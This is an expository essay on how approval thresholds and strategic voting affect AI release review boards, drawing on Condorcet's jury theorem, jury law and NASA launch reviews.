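# Approval thresholds and reviewers' incentives on AI release review boards

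## What a release board decides and how committee voting is modelled

An AI release board is a group, either inside an AI developer or with authority over it, that votes or advises on whether the developer may release a new model. Its members work from test results and reports on the model's safeguards, and they usually have to decide before anyone can be certain that the model is safe. Scholars have studied group decisions of this kind since the eighteenth century, mostly in juries and electorates.

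Suppose a board of five reviewers is deciding whether to release a model, and release needs four approvals. One reviewer ran a test in which the model helped with dangerous biology requests that it should have refused. She has not seen what her four colleagues found. Her vote can change the outcome only if exactly three of them approve, because with fewer approvals the release fails anyway and with all four it goes ahead without her. But if three colleagues approve, they have probably seen reassuring evidence, which affects how much weight she should give her own result.

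People disagree about how the approval threshold affects a reviewer's vote. The simplest view is that a higher threshold makes releases safer because the company has to satisfy more reviewers. Game theorists have argued that it also makes each reviewer more willing to approve, because her vote changes the outcome only when many others have approved. Others expect discussion before the vote to solve this problem, and some think reviewers respond mainly to blame and to how their votes affect their careers.

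### What the reviewers read

Worrying results do turn up shortly before releases. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, began testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its public release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with its separate biological filters switched off rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening, whereas earlier models had refused more often in the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio was an outside tester, but a board member could have had the same result. Such evidence shifts a reviewer's opinion without settling the matter, because she could take it either as a sign that the safeguards were fragile or as a fault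 in one layer that another layer already covered.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a fairly detailed picture of the papers that reach a board. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, receives two main documents. A Capabilities Report sets out how the model did on automated tests of dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each test OpenAI fixes in advance a score which suggests that the model may have crossed a danger threshold. If the scores leave doubt, the group can ask for a "deep dive", for instance laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out harmful behaviour. A Safeguards Report lists the ways in which severe harm could come about, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains. (OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would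 kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.)

These documents leave room for judgement. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. Thresholds can also be open to interpretation. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, having earlier thought only that it might. It used its existing framework, although it had announced in August that it was rewriting it (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

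In theory, a release board can be modelled as a committee of n members that releases an AI system whenever at least k of them approve. This model is useful for working out how the threshold affects the people who vote. AI developers' published rules often differ from it. At OpenAI, for example, the advisory group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

### The parts of the voting model

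The AI model under review is either safe or dangerous. This is a large simplification, because real risk comes in degrees and a real board can ask for more tests or narrower access. But it clearly shows the two mistakes the board can make, which are releasing a dangerous model (a *dangerous release*) and holding back a safe one (a *blocked safe release*).

Before looking at her own evidence, every reviewer assigns the same probability, the *prior*, to the safe state. The prior can include everything the reviewers all know, such as the contents of reports they have all read. Each reviewer then receives a private signal from her own tests or expertise. A *clear signal* points towards "safe" and a *warning signal* towards "dangerous". The signal matches the truth with probability p, its *accuracy*, which is above one half. If p is 0.7, a safe model gives a reviewer a clear signal 70% of the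 time and a warning signal 30% of the time, and these percentages are reversed for a dangerous model. The standard version also assumes that, once the true state is fixed, the reviewers' signals are independent of one another. This assumption fails when reviewers rely on the same flawed test, because the flaw can mislead all of them at once.

Next comes the reviewer's attitude to the two errors. Her *caution level*, q, is the probability of safety that she requires before she prefers release. It follows from how bad she takes each error to be. Let a dangerous release cost her q and a blocked safe release cost her 1 − q, with no cost when the board gets it right. If she thinks the model is safe with probability m, then:

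- releasing has an expected cost of (1 − m) × q, since the release is a mistake only if the model is dangerous;
- blocking has an expected cost of m × (1 − q), since blocking is a mistake only if the model is safe.

Releasing is at least as good as blocking when the expected loss from releasing, (1 − m)q, is no greater than the expected loss from blocking, m(1 − q). This simplifies to m ≥ q. If q is 0.9, a dangerous release has a loss of 0.9 and a blocked safe release has a loss of 0.1, so a reviewer who requires 90% confidence treats the first as nine times as bad as the second. At 0.99 the ratio is 99 to one. In the basic model, all reviewers share the same q, so they have the same preferences and differ only in what they have seen.

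The last part is the *k-of-n rule*, under which release goes ahead if at least k of the n reviewers approve. When k equals n, approval must be unanimous, so every reviewer has a veto.

### Combining evidence with odds

To work out what a reviewer should believe after several pieces of evidence, it is easiest to use odds. The odds of safety are the probability that the model is safe divided by the probability that it is dangerous, so a probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then becomes a multiplication:

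new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if safe ÷ chance of the evidence if dangerous)

For a clear signal the factor in brackets is p/(1 − p). For a warning it is the same fraction upside down.

For example, a reviewer might start with even odds that the model is safe, when each signal is correct with probability p = 0.7. A warning signal multiplies her odds by 3/7, which lowers her probability that the model is safe to 0.3. She then learns that two colleagues had clear signals, each of which multiplies the odds by 7/3. One cancels her warning, and the other raises the odds to 7 to 3, a probability of 0.7. When signals are equally accurate and independent, only the surplus of clear signals over warnings matters.

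The whole analysis can use one example with five reviewers, signals of accuracy 0.7, an even prior and a caution level of 0.9. These numbers keep the arithmetic easy to follow and are not estimates for any company. Someone who could see all five signals would believe the following.

| Clear signals out of five | Odds of safety | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69 to 1 | 0.986 |
| 4 | 12.7 to 1 | 0.927 |
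| 3 | 2.3 to 1 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.43 to 1 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.08 to 1 | 0.073 |
| 0 | 0.01 to 1 | 0.014 |

With a caution level of 0.9, a reviewer who saw all five signals would release the model if four or five were clear and block it otherwise. A reviewer who saw only her own signal and decided alone would always block it, because even a clear signal raises her probability that the model is safe to only 0.7. Release can therefore be justified only by combining several reviewers' signals.

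An even prior may seem too pessimistic for a model that has already been through months of testing, and a caution level of 0.9 too low for harms on the scale that OpenAI describes. The effects of raising both would partly cancel. A reviewer with a prior of 0.9 and a caution level of 0.99 needs evidence that raises the odds from 9 to 99, a factor of 11. Four clear signals and one warning raise them by a factor of 12.7, so she would also require four clear signals out of five. With an even prior and a caution level of 0.99, five clear signals out of five would not be enough.

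### When one vote decides

A reviewer is *pivotal* when her vote decides the outcome, given how the others vote. Under a k-of-n rule, this happens when exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 reviewers approve. In the illustration with k = 4, she is pivotal when three of her four colleagues approve and one rejects.

How much she can learn from that split depends on how her colleagues vote. Suppose they practise *signal voting*, approving on a clear signal and rejecting on a warning (the literature calls this "informative voting"). A three-to-one split then has a 41% chance of arising if the model is safe and an 8% chance if it is dangerous. The ratio of the unrounded figures is 5.4, the same as for two clear signals, because the one warning cancels one of the three clear signals. On any board of n signal voters that requires k approvals, a pivotal reviewer can infer that her colleagues received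 2k − n − 1 more clear signals than warnings. With five reviewers, this surplus is zero at k = 3, two at k = 4 and four at k = 5. If her colleagues approve regardless of what they see, she learns nothing from their approvals.

A reviewer who cares only about the outcome can vote as though she were pivotal, even if she does not know whether she is, because in every other case her vote changes nothing. *Strategic voting* means choosing the vote that is best in the case where it decides the outcome. Each reviewer's best vote depends on how the others tend to vote, so theorists look for an *equilibrium*, a set of voting habits in which no reviewer can gain by changing only her own.

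### From Condorcet to expert committees

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the founding result in 1785, and Miller (1996) states it plainly in *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*. If each member of a group is right with the same probability, above one half but short of certainty, and the members choose independently, a majority vote is right more often than any one member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. Five reviewers who are each right 70% of the time would reach the right majority verdict about 84% of the time. Conversely, if members are right less than half the time, a larger group does worse.

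Miller looked for the effect in 127 multiple-choice tests he had given to undergraduates. For each test, he invented an extra student who gave the most common answer in the class to every question. The average real student scored 62% and the invented one 87%, and the invented student beat the class average in every test. The best real student usually did better than the invented one, averaging 92%. On some questions, an attractive wrong answer drew many students, and the theorem's conditions failed. A safety test that misled everyone in the same direction would harm a release board's vote in a similar way. Miller's students had no reason to think about how their answers would combine with anyone else's.

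Condorcet's reasoning assumes that people vote according to their own evidence. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that this can be irrational even when everyone wants the same result. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) found in *Convicting the Innocent* that requiring a unanimous verdict may lead juries to make many errors of both kinds, convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty.

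A small example in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999) shows why. Three jurors start from even odds, each receives a signal that is right 80% of the time, and each will convict if she thinks guilt is at least 70% likely. Conviction requires a unanimous vote. A juror whose signal points to innocence is pivotal only if the other two vote to convict. If they vote according to their signals, there are two signals of guilt and one of innocence. Guilt is then 80% likely, so she should vote to convict despite her own signal. Under majority rule, she is pivotal only when the other two disagree. Their signals then cancel out, so she does best to follow her own.

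The jury model applies almost directly to a release board. Release corresponds to conviction, "safe" to "guilty", and the caution level to reasonable doubt. In both settings, the action that requires votes is the one people most fear taking wrongly.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer thought it premature to change jury rules based on such results. Real jurors talk before they vote, and a voting rule may also affect how much effort people put into informing themselves. Later work has extended the model from juries to committees of experts, whose members also have professional reputations to protect.

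## The view that a higher threshold makes releases safer

The usual argument for a high threshold is that raising it can block some releases but never add any, as long as reviewers would vote the same way under either threshold. On a board of five, every model that passes a five-vote rule would also pass a four-vote rule, but the five-vote rule also blocks models with exactly four approvals, some of which may be dangerous. This holds however inaccurate the reviewers are and however closely they follow one another, though if all five always vote alike, the higher threshold makes no difference.

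A high threshold also protects the minority on a board. A developer has to satisfy even the most worried reviewer if approval must be unanimous, but it can ignore two reviewers if approval takes only three votes out of five. Courts and engineers have long relied on this reasoning.

### Unanimous juries

English courts began to require unanimous verdicts in the fourteenth century, and in 1367 a court treated a verdict from eleven jurors as no verdict. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts this history in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020). A Louisiana jury had convicted Evangelisto Ramos by ten votes to two, and he received life without parole. In federal court and in 48 states, a single vote to acquit would have prevented the conviction. The Court reversed it, holding that the Constitution requires a unanimous jury to convict anyone of a serious offence.

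The Court relied on history and declined to weigh the costs and benefits of unanimity, so the ruling is weak evidence that unanimity produces better verdicts. The ruling is more useful for its account of how Louisiana abandoned unanimity. Delegates to a state convention in 1898 expected some Black citizens to sit on juries, and they allowed non-unanimous verdicts so that those jurors' votes would not matter. A developer could similarly appoint one or two known sceptics to its release board and set the threshold low enough to approve releases without their votes.

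Justice William Douglas had made a more practical argument in 1972, in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. Louisiana*: jurors who need only ten votes can stop arguing once they have ten. Citing a study of American juries, he noted that the minority eventually wins over an initial majority in roughly one case in ten, and a lower threshold can end the discussion before that happens. Justice Lewis Powell saw no reason to think that twelve votes were more reliable than ten, and he worried that unanimity pushes jurors into compromises that none of them believes in. He also cited figures showing that juries failed to reach a verdict in 5.6% of cases where the law required unanimity and in a little over 3% where it did not. On those figures, the stricter rule changes the result in only a few cases in a hundred, although those may well be the doubtful ones.

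The legal tradition also offers a value for the caution level. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". *Accuracy of Verdicts under Different Jury Sizes and Voting Rules* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2019) connects this maxim with the standard of reasonable doubt. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a juror should require a probability of guilt of 10/11, or about 0.91, which is close to the caution level of 0.9 in the running example.

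### Stopping a launch

Spaceflight is a closer comparison because launch reviewers, like release board members, must judge whether a complicated machine is ready. About two weeks before a shuttle launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, at which each responsible group declared itself "go" or "no-go". Most reviews ended in a unanimous "go" because engineers had usually settled the technical problems beforehand.

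*Getting to "Yes"* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013) describes an exception. In November 2008 a fragment broke off a hydrogen flow valve on the shuttle Endeavour. Engineers did not know how likely this was to happen again on the next flight, or whether a loose fragment could rupture a fuel line. On 20 February 2009 more than a hundred people discussed the problem for nearly fourteen hours. Some thought the risk was low enough to fly. During the meeting, one engineer learned by telephone that a reassuring test had used fragments softer than the real ones. The chairman spoke about how a delay would affect the schedule, which a few participants took as pressure, and then polled the groups. Engineering and safety said "no-go", and NASA delayed the launch. Engineers then developed a way to check the valves for cracks without damaging them. A third review approved the launch on 6 March, and Discovery flew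 safely nine days later.

The safe flight in March shows that blocking a launch can do little harm, though it doesn't show whether a launch in February would have failed. The delay was about three weeks, and the engineers used it to collect the evidence they had lacked. If a release board can likewise review a model again a few weeks later, blocking a safe release does little harm, which supports a high caution level.

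However, NASA did not always let one objection settle the matter. At a review in 2006, about 20 senior officials voted, and two of them, the chief engineer and the head of safety, said "no go" (Kestenbaum 2006, *Safety Concerns Won't Ground Next Space Mission*). The agency's administrator and other senior officials decided to fly anyway (Los Angeles Times, *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*). The safety chief said he had voted "no go" partly to make sure that the decision reached the administrator, so his vote worked as an appeal to a higher level. NASA's later procedure for formal dissent is similar, since an individual's objection can go up through successive levels of management as far as the administrator (NASA 2023, staff presentation). The rule was stricter during the countdown, when NASA's shuttle launch rules required the operator of the automatic launch sequencer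 to stop on a spoken request from the launch team.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

These traditions give reasons to want several approvals, but we need the voting model to work out how many a board should require. Condorcet's theorem covers a simple majority vote on a board with an odd number of members, n. It assumes that reviewers receive independent signals, that they all have the same accuracy p above one half, and that each votes according to their own signal. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises toward 1 as n grows.

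Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove that the chance rises by adding two reviewers at a time. The newcomers can change the majority only if the original group was one vote apart. If the right side was ahead by one, they spoil the result when both are wrong. If the wrong side was ahead by one, they rescue it when both are right. With p = 0.7, the right side is ahead by one 2.3 times as often as the wrong side is, which gives the newcomers more chances to do harm. But they are 5.4 times as likely to be both right as both wrong, and this more than makes up for it. For n = 2m + 1, the gain in accuracy is

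C(n, m) × pᵐ⁺¹ × (1 − p)ᵐ⁺¹ × (2p − 1),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m people from n. The gain is positive whenever p is above one half. Going from three reviewers to five adds 5.3 percentage points and takes the majority's accuracy from 78.4% to 83.7%.

Accuracy tends to 1 because the average lead of right votes over wrong ones, n(2p − 1), grows in proportion to n, while the typical chance variation around it grows only with the square root of n. In a large enough group, chance will therefore almost never wipe out the lead. Chebyshev's inequality, a general limit on how often a random quantity strays far from its average, shows that the majority is wrong with probability at most 4p(1 − p) ÷ [(2p − 1)²n]. With p = 0.7 this is 5.25/n, so 105 reviewers are enough to guarantee an error rate of 5% or less. This bound is loose, and the majority of just 25 reviewers would be right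 about 98% of the time.

No real board should expect to get near certainty this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who draw on the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes.

### The two errors at each threshold

Majority rule treats both errors alike, whereas a release board usually fears one much more than the other. The same model covers any threshold. Let a be the chance that a reviewer approves. Under signal voting, a equals p if the model is safe and 1 − p if it is dangerous. The chance of at least k approvals out of n is then the binomial sum

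P(at least k) = Σ C(n, j) × aʲ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n.

Suppose a board of five that requires four approvals is reviewing a dangerous model, and each reviewer has a 0.3 chance of getting a misleading clear signal. The chance of exactly four approvals is 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7, or 2.8%, and the chance of five is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so the board has a 3.1% chance of approving the model. The table gives the results for every threshold. Its last column shows the average loss per decision with an even prior and a caution level of 0.9.

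| Approvals required | Dangerous models released | Safe models released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 83.2% | 99.8% | 0.374 |
| 2 of 5 | 47.2% | 96.9% | 0.214 |
| 3 of 5 | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0.082 |
| 4 of 5 | 3.1% | 52.8% | 0.037 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.24% | 16.8% | 0.043 |

Moving from a simple majority to unanimity cuts dangerous releases by a factor of 67, which fits the ordinary intuition that a higher threshold is safer. If a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before review, about one released model in six would be dangerous under the three-vote rule, one in 18 under the four-vote rule and one in 70 under unanimity.

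Unanimity blocks five out of six safe models (third column), which is too many in this example. Raising the threshold from four approvals to five prevents 2.8 dangerous releases per hundred dangerous models, but blocks 36 more safe models per hundred. This is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model is at least 12.7 times as bad as blocking a safe one, and a caution level of 0.9 makes it only nine times as bad. A defender of unanimity could fairly reply that nine is far too low for a model that might help someone kill thousands of people.

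### Choosing the best threshold

How many approvals a board should require under signal voting follows from the odds calculation. With s clear signals, the surplus over warnings is 2s − n, and each signal in it multiplies the odds of safety by p/(1 − p) until they reach the required q/(1 − q). Taking logarithms gives the surplus the board needs:

t = ln[(q/(1 − q)) × (odds of danger)] ÷ ln[p/(1 − p)].

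Here the odds of danger are the reciprocal of the prior odds of safety. Since 2s − n must be at least t, the best threshold k* is the smallest whole number at or above (n + t)/2. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, derive a more general rule that gives more skilled members more weight. When all members are equally skilled, the general rule reduces to this one, and no other way of turning the votes into a decision has a lower expected loss.

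In the running example, t is ln 9 ÷ ln(7/3), or about 2.59. Half of 5 + 2.59 is 3.8, so k* is 4, in agreement with the table. Changing the inputs moves the answer:

- With an even prior, four approvals are best for caution levels from just above 0.70 up to 0.927, and five from there up to 0.986. Above that, even five clear signals would not justify release.
- If the prior probability of safety is 0.9 and the caution level stays at 0.9, then t is zero and a simple majority is best.
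- If accuracy falls to 0.6, t rises to 5.4 and a board of five should never release, because even its unanimous approval is too weak as evidence.

The formula partly supports the ordinary view, because a board should require more approvals the more it fears a dangerous release and the more it suspects the model beforehand. But t does not depend on n, so a board needs the same surplus of clear signals whether it has five members or fifty. The best threshold, as a share of the board, therefore falls towards one half as the board grows. With the example's other numbers, unanimity is best for boards of three or four, while a board of nine should require six approvals and a board of 25 should require 14. Guerra and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different model, of criminal trials, in which small unanimous juries and large non-unanimous ones were alternative ways to get accurate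 verdicts.

For a developer that can find more independent reviewers, enlarging the board is better than requiring unanimity. A nine-member board that required six approvals would release 2.5% of dangerous models and 73% of safe ones, both better than the rates for a board that required four of five. Unanimity gets worse as a board grows because each new member might receive a false warning. A ten-member board that required unanimity would release fewer than 3% of safe models.

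### If reviewers' habits stay the same

All these figures depend on reviewers voting the same way whatever the threshold. In the table, each reviewer approves a dangerous model 30% of the time, whether the board needs one approval or five. Guerra and colleagues explicitly assume that jurors never vote against their own signals, which isolates the effects of jury size and voting rule. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich likewise define the best rule as the one that would do best if everyone voted on their signals, but they warn that a group may decide badly under that rule if its members vote strategically.

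A modest change in reviewers' habits would cancel the benefit of requiring a fifth vote. Suppose that, once the board required unanimity, each reviewer began to approve despite two out of every seven warnings, perhaps because she trusted her colleagues to catch anything serious. She would then approve a dangerous model 50% of the time instead of 30%. The chance that all five reviewers approved it would be 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, the same as under the four-vote rule with signal voting.

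## The view that a higher threshold makes each reviewer readier to approve

Austen-Smith and Banks, and later Feddersen and Pesendorfer, argued that a careful reviewer who does her own work would deliberately approve despite warnings when the threshold is high. If all five reviewers must approve, her vote matters only when her four colleagues have approved, and their four approvals may be better evidence than her one warning.

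### What a pivotal reviewer should believe

If everyone else practises signal voting, a pivotal reviewer's colleagues have seen 2k − n − 1 more clear signals than warnings. Her own signal raises that surplus by one if it is clear and lowers it by one if it is a warning. Each signal in the surplus multiplies the odds of safety by p/(1 − p), so with an even prior she faces odds of

(p/(1 − p))²ᵏ⁻ⁿ⁻² if she holds a warning, and

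(p/(1 − p))²ᵏ⁻ⁿ if her own signal is clear.

She prefers release when these odds reach q/(1 − q), which is 9 in the running example of five reviewers with accuracy 0.7 and a caution level of 0.9.

| Approvals required | Odds of safety if pivotal with a warning | Odds if pivotal with a clear signal | Her best vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.01 | 0.08 | Reject on either signal |
| 2 of 5 | 0.08 | 0.43 | Reject on either signal |
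| 3 of 5 | 0.43 | 2.3 | Reject on either signal |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3 | 12.7 | Follow her signal |
| 5 of 5 | 12.7 | 69 | Approve on either signal |

When the threshold rises by one vote, a pivotal reviewer can infer one more clear signal and one fewer warning among her colleagues, so the odds go up by a factor of (7/3)², or 5.4, from each row to the next. Under the five-vote rule, a pivotal reviewer who has received a warning knows that the other four signals are clear. She would release the model if she could see all five signals, so she should approve. Under the three-vote rule, a reviewer with a clear signal is pivotal when her colleagues are split two against two. She should reject, because three clear signals and two warnings don't give her the odds of 9 she requires.

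Only the four-vote rule makes signal voting an equilibrium. It is also the threshold k* that minimised the average loss when everyone followed their signals. Austen-Smith and Banks showed that when members are equally skilled and want the same thing, signal voting is an equilibrium if and only if the voting rule is the best one for signal voters. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich give a short proof that the best rule makes signal voting an equilibrium. If one member could improve the result under that rule by departing from her signal, the board could write her departure into the rule and get better decisions from the same signals, so the original rule would not have been the best.

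The result differs from advice to vote one's honest opinion. Laslier and Weibull (2006), in *Commitee decisions*, separate *informative* voting, which follows the signal, from *sincere* voting, which means voting as one would if deciding alone. With an even prior, the two coincide only if the caution level lies between 1 − p and p, here between 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.9 they differ, because a reviewer deciding alone would block the model even on a clear signal. Five sincere reviewers would therefore never release a model, whatever the threshold. So even the well-behaved four-vote board depends on strategic reasoning, because its members approve on evidence that none of them would act on alone.

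The effect can also arise under simple majority rule. Laslier and Weibull let the signals be more accurate in one state than in the other, which seems likely for safety tests. Suppose reviewers get a warning from 90% of dangerous models but a clear signal from only 60% of safe ones. They start with even odds that a model is safe, and they consider blocking a safe model as bad as releasing a dangerous one. On a five-person board that requires three approvals, a reviewer's vote decides the outcome when her colleagues split two against two. If they vote according to their signals, that split is 7.1 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one, because dangerous models rarely produce two clear signals out of four. Her own warning lowers the odds that the model is safe to 3.2 to 1, which still favours release. If she were deciding alone, the same warning would put the odds at 0.44 to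 1, and she would block the model.

### Solving for the equilibrium

The table above gives one reviewer's best reply to four signal voters, but it doesn't show how the whole board will vote, because all five reviewers can reason the same way. Under the five-vote rule, if every warned reviewer approved, approvals would carry no information. A warned reviewer would then have only her own warning to go on, which gives odds of 3/7, and she would reject. But if no warned reviewer approved, she would face odds of 12.7 and want to approve. In a symmetric equilibrium, where all reviewers follow the same strategy, warned reviewers must therefore approve just often enough to make each of them indifferent between approving and rejecting.

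Let x be the chance that a warned reviewer approves under the five-vote rule, while reviewers with clear signals always approve.

1. A reviewer then approves a safe model with probability 0.7 + 0.3x and a dangerous one with probability 0.3 + 0.7x.
2. Four approvals multiply the odds of safety by the fourth power of the ratio between these two probabilities. Her own warning multiplies them by 3/7.
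3. She is indifferent when the product equals 9, so the fourth power must equal 21 and the ratio itself must be 2.14.
4. Setting (0.7 + 0.3x) ÷ (0.3 + 0.7x) equal to 2.14 gives x = 0.048.

Reviewers who receive a warning approve about 4.8% of the time. This raises each reviewer's probability of approving a dangerous model from 0.3 to 0.334, so all five approve it with probability 0.334⁵, or 0.41%. All five approve a safe model with probability 0.714⁵, or 18.6%.

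Under the three-vote rule, warned reviewers always reject, and the unknown is the chance y that a reviewer with a clear signal approves. She is pivotal when two colleagues approve and two reject. Each approval still multiplies the odds by 7/3, because only people with clear signals ever approve. A rejection tells her less than a warning would, since some of those who reject had clear signals, and it multiplies the odds by (1 − 0.7y) ÷ (1 − 0.3y). Including her own signal, indifference requires

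(7/3)³ × [(1 − 0.7y) ÷ (1 − 0.3y)]² = 9.

The ratio in square brackets must be 0.842, which gives y = 0.354. Reviewers with clear signals approve only about 35% of the time.

| Approvals required | Approve on a clear signal | Approve on a warning | Dangerous models released | Safe models released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 35% | 0% | 1.0% | 10.1% | 0.0495 |
| 4 of 5 | 100% | 0% | 3.1% | 52.8% | 0.0374 |
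| 5 of 5 | 100% | 4.8% | 0.41% | 18.6% | 0.0426 |

Each reviewer becomes more willing to approve with each increase in the threshold. If only one or two approvals were required, reviewers would reject whatever they saw and the board would release nothing, at an average loss of 0.05. Requiring three approvals makes the loss only slightly lower. Requiring four gives the lowest loss, as it did when everyone followed their signals.

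These results partly support the ordinary view of thresholds. Going from three required approvals to four triples the share of dangerous models that get through, contrary to what a defender of high thresholds would expect. But it also releases five times as many safe models, so if half of all models are safe before review, the dangerous share of released models falls from one in 11 to one in 18. Under unanimity, it falls to one in 46. Strategic voting raises dangerous releases under unanimity by about 70%, from 0.24% to 0.41%, but that is still a seventh of the rate under the four-vote rule. Giving every reviewer on this board a veto blocks too many safe models, but it does keep dangerous ones out.

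Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, show that reviewers with identical warnings can vote differently without choosing at random. If each warning comes with some incidental detail that varies from one reviewer to another, reviewers whose detail falls on one side of a cutoff can approve and the rest can reject, with the same results for the board as if they had voted at random.

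The assumption that reviewers know how often their colleagues approve despite a warning is more demanding. *Cross-Validation Equilibrium* (2026) instead assumes that people learn from a limited sample of past cases. In its example, two voters must agree for a reform to pass. In the efficient standard equilibrium, a voter with a bad signal votes for the reform half the time. Voters who learn from noisy data can vote for it more often, so knowing little about how colleagues vote doesn't necessarily make a reviewer more cautious.

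### When unanimity releases more dangerous models

Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that a jury required to be unanimous can convict more innocent people than one that decides by majority, which is more disturbing than any result in the table. Similarly, if the five-person board's reviewers are less cautious, requiring unanimity releases more dangerous models than majority rule does. Suppose the reviewers consider the two errors equally bad, so that q is 0.5 and they need only even odds that a model is safe to approve it. Under majority rule, signal voting is then an equilibrium, and the board releases 16.3% of dangerous models and 83.7% of safe ones.

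Under unanimity, a warned reviewer is indifferent when (3/7) times the fourth power of the approval ratio equals 1, so the ratio must be 1.24. Solving for x as before gives 0.58, which means warned reviewers approve more often than not. The board then releases 17.8% of dangerous models and only 51.2% of safe ones. Both errors are more common than under majority rule. If everyone had kept to signal voting, the board would have released 0.24% of dangerous models under unanimity.

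The reversal depends on the caution level, and it does not occur on the cautious five-person board. At any caution level from about 0.51 to 0.91, that board releases fewer dangerous models under unanimity than under majority rule. Above 0.91, majority rule again releases fewer, but only because reviewers are so wary of casting the deciding vote that a majority board releases fewer than 4% of safe models. Above 0.927, unanimity is the best threshold, and a warned reviewer has no reason to approve. Someone who thinks a dangerous release is 20 or 50 times as bad as a blocked safe one can therefore accept the whole theory and still want to require all five votes.

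Under signal voting, adding reviewers to a unanimous board makes dangerous releases rarer, and a board of ten would let through about six dangerous models in a million. In equilibrium, however, reviewers offset the added vetoes by approving more often when warned. With q at 0.9, warned reviewers approve 4.8% of the time on a board of five and 41% on a board of ten, and the dangerous-release rate rises slightly, from 0.41% to 0.48%. With q at 0.5, the rate rises from 14% on a board of three to 18% on a board of five and 20% on a board of ten.

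These rates approach a limit that has a simple formula. On a very large board almost every warned reviewer approves, and the chance that she rejects shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Write that chance as c/n. A dangerous model gives each reviewer a warning with probability p, so it survives all n votes with probability (1 − pc/n)ⁿ, which tends to e⁻ᵖᶜ. For a safe model the limit is e⁻⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾ᶜ. The ratio of the second to the first must be large enough to offset one warning and still reach the required odds, so

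e⁽²ᵖ⁻¹⁾ᶜ = [q/(1 − q)] × [p/(1 − p)].

Solving for c and substituting it gives the share of dangerous models that a very large unanimous board releases:

[(1 − q)(1 − p) ÷ (qp)]^(p/(2p − 1)).

With p at 0.7, this is 22.7% for a caution level of 0.5 and 0.49% for a caution level of 0.9. The rate does not go to zero, however many reviewers the developer adds.

If the threshold is any fixed fraction of the board below one, both errors go to zero as the board grows. At a caution level of 0.9, the reversal between majority rule and unanimity must therefore appear at some size, which is about 33 members under the standard assumptions I used. Unanimity is clearly wasteful well before that. A unanimous board of 25 would release 0.49% of dangerous models and 12% of safe ones. If the same board required 14 approvals, which is k* for its size, it would release 0.60% of dangerous models and 96% of safe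 ones. Feddersen and Pesendorfer accordingly favoured larger juries with a supermajority rule over unanimous ones.

The lower bound on the error rate holds even if reviewers do not agree on an exact prior, which nobody has for a new AI model. In *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, Ryan (2019) models jurors who consider a range of possible priors and judge each vote by its worst case within that range. Such a juror cannot simply reason as if her vote were decisive, because the worst case may change with her vote. Even so, the chance that a jury that must be unanimous convicts an innocent defendant stays above a fixed level as the jury grows, provided that jurors do not all acquit regardless of the evidence.

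### Whether strategic voting makes a board worse

A result that the economist Andrew McLennan proved in 1998 suggests that a developer need not discourage strategic voting. As Duggan and Martinelli report it, among all the voting habits that identical jurors could share, the one that serves them best is always an equilibrium.

Because the reviewers all have the same aims, their best shared habit is an equilibrium. If one reviewer could improve the outcome by departing from it, every reviewer could make that departure with some tiny probability. Nearly always, either nobody or just one person would depart, so the outcome would improve on average, and the original habit would not have been the best one. Therefore, for a given threshold, reviewers in their best equilibrium do at least as well by their own standards as signal voters would. In the running example, strategic voting cuts the average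 loss under the three-vote rule from 0.082 to 0.0495. Under unanimity the loss barely changes, from 0.0427 to 0.0426.

Costinot and Kartik (2005) conclude in *On Optimal Voting Rules with Homogeneous Preferences* that the best voting rule is the same whether members vote strategically, follow their signals mechanically, or are some unknown mixture of the two. Under the best rule, k*, voting by signal produces the decision that someone with all the signals would make, so a strategic member can't improve on it. Under any other rule, the board makes the wrong decision for some combination of signals, however its members vote. A developer that knows roughly how accurate and how cautious its reviewers are can therefore pick the threshold as if they all followed their signals.

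On this reading, Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result is more a warning about thresholds above k* than a discovery about unanimity. If q is below 1, k* falls below n once the board is large enough, and even a designer who ignored strategic voting would then reject unanimity. Costinot and Kartik make this point. I find the two papers' mathematics consistent, though people draw conflicting lessons from them.

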